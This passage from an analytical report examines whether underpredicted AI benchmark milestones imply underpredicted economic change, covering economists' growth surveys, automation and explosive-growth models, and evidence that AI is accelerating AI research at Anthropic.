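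The forecasters should also answer conditional questions, such as what share of bookkeeping hours AI will do if the test score reaches 90%. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 70% and a share of 10%, but would expect a share of 20% if the score were 90%. The score reaches 90% and the share turns out to be 12%. Both original forecasts were too low, which looks like the same error carrying over from the benchmark to the economic question, even though the forecaster would have overestimated the share if given the correct score. A rule that raised every economic forecast after a benchmark miss would have overcorrected this one.

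Researchers would have to choose the questions before seeing any results, so that the results couldn't influence the choice. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, the biggest error was on public awareness of AI, which had grown much less than the scenario predicted. In a comment on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one of its authors said that perhaps they should have left this category out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a good reason to exclude it, but excluding it would also have made the project's estimated dates earlier. An up-to-date starting figure for every question would also help, since an outdated one can produce an apparent error in economic judgement, as it did with revenue.

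Getting enough pairs is a harder problem. If errors on the two kinds of question are about equally spread, telling a β of 0.3 from a β of 0.5 takes roughly 85 independent pairs. In the earlier example, a β of 0.3 gave a corrected wait of 26 years and a β of 0.5 gave 20. Pairs that resolve in the same year are not independent. If shared shocks give them a correlation of 0.5, ten pairs a year provide less information than two independent ones, and the study would take more than 40 years. With a correlation of 0.1, it would take about 16. Researchers should therefore look for kinds of work and countries that differ as much as possible.

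AI forecasters could answer the questions cheaply, but adding forecasters of any kind would not produce more outcomes to check the forecasts against. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Around late 2025, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Alexander adds that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

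*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It treats extending such methods to long-range questions as an open problem. These tournaments would show who forecasts benchmarks well, but they would also have to include economic questions to show whether that skill carries over to them.

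### What will resolve by 2030

AI Digest's 2026 survey, which closed in January, asked what respondents expected at the end of this year for benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its results will allow a second comparison of how forecasters do on revenue and on benchmarks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has already made some of the forecasts needed to check whether the same people err the same way on AI benchmarks and economic questions. Its members have forecast LiveCodeBench Pro scores for 2030 and, for 2026, 2030 and 2040, the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies with no more than a year's experience. Programming scores and junior hiring are natural to compare, though interest rates or a recession could change hiring independently of AI. The institute also plans to find out what the panellists who did best on questions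 like LiveCodeBench Pro believe about other topics.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. They include labour-force participation in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and US spending on computer research. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Many of the same people forecast scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2022, so researchers will be able to check whether their errors on the economy eight years out run in the same direction as their errors on benchmarks. However, the benchmark and economic forecasts cover different horizons, and each question will have only one outcome.

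## How much growth would follow from very capable AI

Even if underpredicted benchmark milestones mean that very capable AI will arrive earlier than forecasters expect, their economic forecasts would need a large correction only if such AI would greatly raise growth. Most economists doubt that it would, but some economic models imply growth of 15% to 30% a year once AI can do enough of what people do.

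### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked the question most directly, in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

The economists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the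 rapid one 14%.

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth in the late 2040s. The last column gives the typical respondent's 80% confidence interval for growth if progress is rapid.

| Group | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
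| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |

The economists' figures imply that rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be under their overall forecast. That is a big gain but far from an industrial revolution. The economists were very unsure, though. An economy growing at 1% a year takes 70 years to double, and one growing at 7% takes about ten. The AI experts' opinions varied even more, and a quarter of them expected growth of at least 10% in the rapid scenario.

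These forecasts imply that even a large upward revision to the predicted pace of AI progress would barely change expected economic growth. Weighting the economists' median growth forecast for each scenario by that scenario's average probability gives growth of about 2.6%. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two probabilities proportionally, increases this to about 3.0%.

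A second sample is consistent with this. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its own expert panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was the same 2.5%. For 2050 it was 3.0%, half a point higher.

The economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason for their caution. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips, power and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. According to Karger and colleagues, respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles.

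Some economists forecast low growth even though they thought AI could have large effects. One thought rapid progress could cut growth to zero because AI might destroy most of civilisation. Others expected so many people to stop working that output would suffer. In both cases, output growth is a poor measure of how much AI would change the world.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

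The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, rather than over its economic effects. If he is right, better evidence about AI's pace, including errors in benchmark forecasts, should settle much of the argument about growth. Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

Two economists' growth forecasts can differ solely because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or solely because they disagree about how much growth it would bring. In the first case, suppose both expect 3% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 2.1%. In the second case, both give rapid progress a 50% chance, but one expects it to bring 5% growth instead of 3%. Their overall forecasts are then 3.5% and 2.5%.

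Real economists differ in both ways, and each is also unsure. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the parts were:

| Source of the variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
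| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore accounted for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about its pace. Disagreement about effects spread the forecasts by a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and disagreement about pace by about 0.08. The shares of variance were almost the same for 2050. But most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

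The 0.3% is tiny partly because these economists expected similar growth in every scenario. If rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth, giving it a 40% chance instead of a 10% chance barely changes the forecast. Karger and colleagues give a worked example with a larger gap between scenarios. Two hypothetical forecasters expect growth of 6% and 8% in the rapid scenario and 2% or a little more otherwise, and they give rapid progress chances of 10% and 40%. Their disagreement about pace accounts for more than three times as much variance as their disagreement about effects. So the survey shows that AI's pace matters little to the growth forecasts of people who already think its effects will be small.

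The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. When forecasting growth under "rapid progress", one person might imagine AI just good enough to qualify, while another imagines far better AI. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. This second problem is probably minor, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points.

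Cunningham's view fits published forecasts better. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them with their assumptions. Acemoglu estimates 0.07 percentage points a year, assuming that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that using it will be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. Korinek and Suh get growth of about 18% a year by assuming that AI automates every task within 20 years. These assumptions about AI differ so much that the forecasts could be very far apart even if the forecasters agreed about economics.

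Even so, correcting Acemoglu's view of AI's abilities would not bring his estimate close to theirs. If AI could help with all tasks instead of 20%, and nothing else in the calculation changed, the gain would be five times as large, or about 0.35 percentage points a year. The remaining gap comes from different assumptions about how often using AI is profitable and how much it saves.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by an institute at Anthropic, applies different assumptions about AI to the same economic model. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

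This looks like strong support for Cunningham, but the scenarios also differ in how widely firms use AI. The model splits the cost share in the earlier productivity formula into three parts, so the gain is roughly

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × saving on it.

In the middle scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. A benchmark surprise might justify raising the 0.30, which is the share of tasks AI affects. Doubling that share to 60% would double the gain to about 6%. But the 0.40 depends on adoption, and test scores are weak evidence about adoption.

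### Tasks that AI cannot do

Bottleneck tasks are the ones that hold back output because AI can't yet do them. The simplest model of them assumes that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. For example, an office might have ten people who each do one of the ten equal tasks that go into a report. If AI takes over nine of the tasks at no cost, and the nine people who did them move to the tenth, then ten people do the task that one did before, and the office produces ten times as many reports.

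In general, if AI automates a share *f* of the work, output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Added growth if this takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2% a year |
| 50% | 2 | 7% a year |
| 80% | 5 | 17% a year |
| 90% | 10 | 26% a year |
| 99% | 100 | 58% a year |

Raising the share of tasks that are automated from 20% to 30% increases output by only 14%, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles output. The last tasks to be automated therefore matter most for growth, and benchmarks probably cover them worst. A forecaster could badly underestimate AI's progress on the first half of all tasks and still be roughly right about growth if the other half proved hard to automate.

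The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. Automating 90% of tasks over 50 years would add only about 5 percentage points to annual growth. The extra growth would end when automation stopped, although output would stay ten times as high as it would have been without the automation.

The model leaves out several things that would reduce the gain. AI isn't free, and if it did each task for a tenth of the old cost, automating 90% of tasks would raise output about fivefold. Not all displaced workers can do the remaining work. If only half of them moved to it and the rest stayed idle, free automation of 90% of tasks would multiply output by 5.5, and if none moved, output wouldn't rise at all. Buildings, land and energy could also run short.

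Assuming fixed proportions is too pessimistic in another respect, since people can buy more of whatever becomes cheap. Korinek and colleagues assume some substitution between tasks. If labour is the only other input, the amount they assume implies that automating 20% of tasks for free would multiply output by about 1.6, and automating 90% would multiply it by 100. The simple model also ignores new products and any discoveries that AI makes.

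Despite its faults, the model helps to interpret the economists' forecasts. They expected rapid progress to make the economy 25% larger by 2050. The model produces that increase if AI automates an extra fifth of the work people would otherwise still be doing. Yet the rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks by 2030. The economists must have expected employers to leave much of that ability unused for 20 years, or some other obstacle to prevent most of the gain.

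The economists' other answers suggest they pictured people still doing most of the work. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, with unemployment at 6%. The median economist also expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours.

### The case for explosive growth

The opposing view starts from what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. At present, a country can invest its output in more machines but not in more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* explains that if AI substitutes for people, the economy can invest its output in more AI workers as well as more machines. The added workers and machines then produce more output, which can be invested in still more of both.

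If all the work is done this way, a simple formula gives the growth rate:

growth = *s* × *q* − *d*,

where *s* is the share of output invested, *q* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and AI workers, and *d* is the share of them that wears out each year. In Korinek and colleagues' model of today's economy, a dollar of capital goes with about 29 cents of output a year, and 5% of it wears out. If those figures still held when AI did all the work, investing a quarter of output would give growth of only about 2%. To reach 30%, each dollar would have to produce about $1.40 a year, or 70 cents if the economy invested half its output. Explosive growth therefore requires AI workers that are cheap for what they produce, as well as able to replace people.

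New ideas could raise *q* over time. According to Karger and colleagues, a review by Trammell and Korinek found that growth could keep accelerating in theoretical models where AI automates both production and research. But Korinek and colleagues find that, even in their extreme scenario, faster research raises output per worker by less than 1% by 2030, because physical tasks slow research and discoveries take decades to accumulate. They consider this a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

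Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They also expect a long wait for transformative AI, so believing in explosive growth doesn't require believing that transformative AI will arrive soon. They list regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI as possible obstacles. Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* reports that they give regulation up to a one-in-three chance of preventing explosive growth. They doubt that one country could stop it alone, because industrial technology spread even though England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers.

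Erdil also led work on GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. With its standard settings, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth took off more easily in the model than they had expected. According to Cunningham, growth in GATE may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. In the fixed-proportions model, 20% growth from that point would require automation to rise from 30% to about 42% of tasks in one year.

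GATE also assumes that someone chooses investment to benefit everyone over the long run. On that assumption, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion. The five American technology companies that spend the most on data centres invested about $450 billion that year, including spending unrelated to AI. Erdil himself did not expect US growth to average 30% over the following ten years.

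History gives some support to each side. In Asterisk's debate, the advocate of explosive growth pointed out that China, South Korea and other Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year. But they did so partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had, whereas very capable AI would be new to every country. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that electricity, computers and the internet never changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy, which has stayed at about 2%. Perhaps all those inventions were needed just to keep growth at that rate, and AI will do the same. This is a good argument about AI that automates part of the work, as those inventions did, but it is much weaker against AI that can do nearly all of it, because no earlier technology could.

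### Whether economists are underestimating the effect

Nobody can yet score the economists' conditional forecasts, and the first results may not test them well. For average growth from 2025 to 2029, the typical economist's 80% range was 1.0% to 4.0% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% if AI progress is rapid, so growth of 3% would fit both. Most of those five years would also pass before the AI described in the rapid scenario arrives, so the forecasts for the 2040s are the better test.

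The forecasts may be too low. Karger and colleagues displayed past growth rates prominently and suspect that respondents stayed too close to them. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The 3.5% forecast may therefore partly reflect AI with less capable robotics than in the rapid scenario.

Another sign comes from asking about growth indirectly. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. Using the median answers, the model projects an economy about 8% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. When Karger and colleagues asked the public to forecast growth directly, the answer was 2.4% a year. The economy would then be only about 2% larger after five years than under the 2% annual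 growth that the model assumes without AI. Either people don't see how much growth their expectations about AI imply, or the model overestimates the growth that would follow from those expectations. Because the surveys questioned different people, we can't tell which from this comparison.

On the other hand, the economists were already more optimistic than most official forecasters. Their overall growth forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5%, compared with 1.3% and 1.6% in the two long-range projections that Karger and colleagues found. The AI experts, who had the most reason to believe in rapid change, gave a median forecast of 5.3% in the rapid scenario. The forecasters who underpredicted benchmarks were mainly superforecasters and AI experts, so their record is weak evidence about how well economists judge the effects of a given level of AI.

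Even if the economists' growth forecasts were as far off as the worst benchmark forecasts, growth would still be far from explosive. They expected rapid progress to add one percentage point to their overall forecast of 2.5%. If they underestimated that addition fourfold, as Hypermind's forecasters did with the MATH score, growth would be 6.5%. For growth to reach 30%, the addition would have to be about 27 times as large as they thought. In the fixed-proportions model, one extra point of growth a year for a decade means automating about a tenth of all work, and 27 extra points means automating about nine-tenths. An error that large would require the economists to be wrong about how much of the economy's work AI takes over, including work that no benchmark measures.

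## Whether automated AI research links narrow success to broad change

Success on checkable tasks could affect the whole economy even if benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well AI can do most jobs, because AI research involves many checkable tasks. If today's systems can speed up that research, it may produce systems that can do the jobs today's systems can't.

### The argument from checkable research

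Patel, who had argued for more than a year that models lacked abilities most jobs require, made the case for this in November 2026. It has four steps:

1. AI already solves extremely hard mathematical problems when people state them precisely and can check the answers.
2. AI research has many problems of this kind. A company can try a new training method and measure whether the resulting model is better.
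3. AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.
4. Automated research will then fit so much progress into one year that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything. For example, GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. GPT-6 is nonetheless far better than GPT-3 at practically any task, and Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as was made between those two models. They came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as its recent average.

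This argument replaces the original argument's second premise, which was that forecasters missed benchmark milestones because they underestimated AI progress in general. It assumes instead that they underestimated AI's progress on checkable work and that enough AI research is checkable. The third premise is still needed, because a forecaster whose date for transformative AI already allowed for automated research would not need to correct it.

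### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled relative to progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

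The published evidence is mainly about AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

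Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The other companies may instead have sped up less, in which case Anthropic's doubling is a poor guide to the pace of the whole field.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

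Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. This is weak confirmation, since both estimates come from Anthropic's data.

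METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is harder to defend than the doubling. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Progress can speed up without automated research, since the acceleration that Epoch AI found came from reasoning models, which human researchers developed. But those models appeared during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain why progress sped up again afterward.

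AECI consists of benchmark scores, so it has the same weakness as the benchmark results that began this argument. METR is uncertain about the link between its estimate and wider real-world ability. At OpenAI, agents' success on researchers' ordinary tasks seems to have grown more slowly than their time horizon on METR's tests. The assessment is therefore good evidence that one company is raising scores faster with AI's help, but much weaker evidence that research is producing broadly capable systems sooner.

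### Limited computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. This limit makes METR's result more striking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress despite this limit, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

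In Cotra's calculation, models improve through more training computation and better methods. If each accounted for half of past progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods accounted for two-thirds of past progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

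Better methods in turn require both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

pace of better methods = √(labour × experimental computation).

If experimental computation has not sped up, researchers must get four to nine times as much done for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her final estimate of the required speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to that estimate. But such reports deserve little weight, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

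The result also depends on METR's doubling. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and each input previously accounted for half of it, methods need to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour needs to be a little over three times as productive.

In Cotra's model, a shortage of chips slows research but never stops it, because the model assumes that the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour. A hundredfold increase in labour therefore still makes methods improve ten times as fast. If every experiment instead needed a fixed amount of labour and a fixed number of chips, extra labour would add nothing once all the chips were in use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and a year is short compared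 with the periods covered by the forecasts at issue.

AI could ease the shortage by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming, they had the model under test propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks with the same agent and chip time, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

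Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could reach a given score with less than half the chip time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because models did far better on some tasks than on others. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months.

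The best scores that models achieved with the full 40 hours have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can grow faster than scores because progress on a task usually slows towards the end. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the rest. A model that is always about 5% ahead will match the expert's final score after 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient. The three-month doubling time is therefore relevant to how much work a company can get from its chips, but it greatly exaggerates how fast the results are improving.

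The tasks are also small compared with research at a leading company, where one experiment may use thousands of chips. An approach that works best on one chip may fail at that scale. Even so, *TasteVal* is a reason not to treat the supply of chips as a fixed limit on research.

### Choosing what to measure

Another objection is that research can be checked only after someone has decided what to check. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, wrote that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. If so, an AI that is excellent at raising a score would still depend on people for the hardest part, which is designing those measures.

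Patel replies that good general measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training data. Another is how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. A third, more fanciful measure is whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. But measures like these can stop working once developers optimise for them. For example, training a model on thousands of games could make it quicker at learning the next one but no quicker at learning a firm's bookkeeping.

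Patel's view has better support from history, because at least two methods that researchers developed using narrow measures have spread widely. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for general text and images. They first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models became useful in many other fields. But neither method gave models the ability to learn a job over months, so their success doesn't show that the next method will.

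*TasteVal* includes a small test of how models perform without a ready-made measure. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid from the model both the scoring method and the data it would normally use to check its progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the scores as they worked.

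Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its training data, and they were often poor predictors of the real score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test contained. Models can evidently do some of the work Wu describes, but the new task descriptions still contained hints about what a good result would be, and nobody asked the models to decide which problem was worth studying.

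They were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from lucky results. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. A researcher who makes this mistake can spend months building on improvements that aren't real, and an automated company would make it many times.

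Toby Ord raises a similar doubt when he points out that proof is only part of mathematics. If AI research depends on ideas that open up new fields, then solving Millennium problems is weak evidence that AI can automate it. Patel answers that mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, and that 15 years of progress in deep learning have required little new theory.

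His example is again the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. By then, many of them knew that attention, a way of passing information between distant parts of a text, made it easier to spread training over many processors. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that knows the whole literature might have done it. But the example benefits from hindsight, since nobody has counted the combinations that looked as promising in 2015 and led nowhere.

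*TasteVal* gives some support to both sides. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' final entries by originality, and none included a component missing from the existing literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts' entries had no invented components either, which weakens this as evidence for Ord. Of the human entries, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard one and 8% changed the structure of a known part. Good research on these tasks evidently didn't require invention, but a 40-hour task can't settle whether good research over a decade does.

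### How far the acceleration could go

Research automation could bring transformative AI forward by a few years or by decades, depending mostly on whether the pace of progress keeps rising. Suppose AI able to do nearly all work was still 20 years away at the rate of progress before October 2025. The table shows how long it would take at other rates.

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Wait |
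|---|---|
| 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range | 15 years |
| 1.4 times, the estimate including all developers | 14 years |
| 2 times, METR's main estimate | 10 years |
| 3 times, the high end of METR's range | 7 years |
| 2 times at first, then doubling every year | 3 years |

The calculation's least supported assumption is that faster progress on well-specified tasks means equally fast progress on everything else. Even so, the gap between steady and compounding doubling rates is nearly as large as the gap between the lowest and highest steady rates.

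The AI Futures Project expects the pace to keep rising. In November, it forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming developers don't deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They reached similar dates for the automated researcher by several methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how much research AI carries out gave late 2027. According to figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of that work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. These methods all use recent data from the AI companies, often from Anthropic alone, so their agreement is weaker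 evidence than it looks.

The earliest date, February 2027, came from the project's detailed model. The authors kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure they had derived from METR's estimates. Such a large speed-up by November was very unlikely in the model, so the date comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth since then, the date moved later.

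If METR's estimate is too high, that method selects the wrong futures. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, while the same calculation with the 1.4 estimate gives about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. A result of 1.3 is at the top of that range, so there would be little reason to revise a forecast like his.

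*TasteVal*'s results shift the same model's forecasts in the same direction. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into it, the chance that better research judgement alone would sustain an ever-faster acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it uses the measure that has accelerated rather than the final scores, which have not accelerated.

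Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback would go that far. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving AI research by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it could, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

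METR's assessment is some evidence against Erdil's view, because progress sped up without faster growth in training computation. But a doubling is far smaller than an increase of many orders of magnitude, and everything METR published is consistent with a feedback loop that doubles the pace of progress and then fades.

The two probabilities have very different effects on a forecast. Suppose someone had ignored research automation and their median for AI able to do nearly all work was 2045. Adding Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 moves the median to the year by which they had previously seen a 37.5% chance (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5), which might be only a few years earlier. Adding a chance above 50% moves the median to before 2029. A single transfer coefficient describes this badly because it shortens every wait proportionally, while most of the correction is a new chance of a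 very early date.

### Data, time and the rest of the work

An automated AI researcher may still lack the data that other jobs require. Patel accepts that data matters a lot. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in a model's initial training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples. Both tasks require expertise only in machine learning, so AI could presumably do them too.

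That answer works well for knowledge that people have already written down, but less well for the biologist's slides or a firm's habits, which no filter can extract from the web. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for data to shrink quickly once research is automated, so that a system could learn such things from experience, as people do. This may well happen, but his forecast assumes that automated research will find the hardest missing ability.

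Adding researchers also can't shorten some experiments. If testing whether a system can learn a job over six months takes six months, ten rounds of improvement take five years when each depends on the one before. Developers could use shorter tests, such as a new video game, but they would have to trust that the shorter test predicts the result of the longer one. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and fold laundry with a robot at about human speed. Those would be advances beyond text, but neither involves learning a job over months.

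Research automation does not affect the fourth premise of the original argument. A company can automate its laboratory without any hospital, factory or tax office changing how it works, so economic transformation still has to wait for deployment. But the larger the error in the capability forecast, the larger the deployment error needed to cancel it. In the earlier example, a forecaster expected the capability in 2045 and transformation 15 years later, in 2060. If automated research brings the capability in 2030, deployment would have to take 30 years, twice as long as expected, for 2060 still to be right. Waymo's 2018 plan for a million trips a day was too optimistic by more than a factor of two, although Waymo had to build a fleet of cars.
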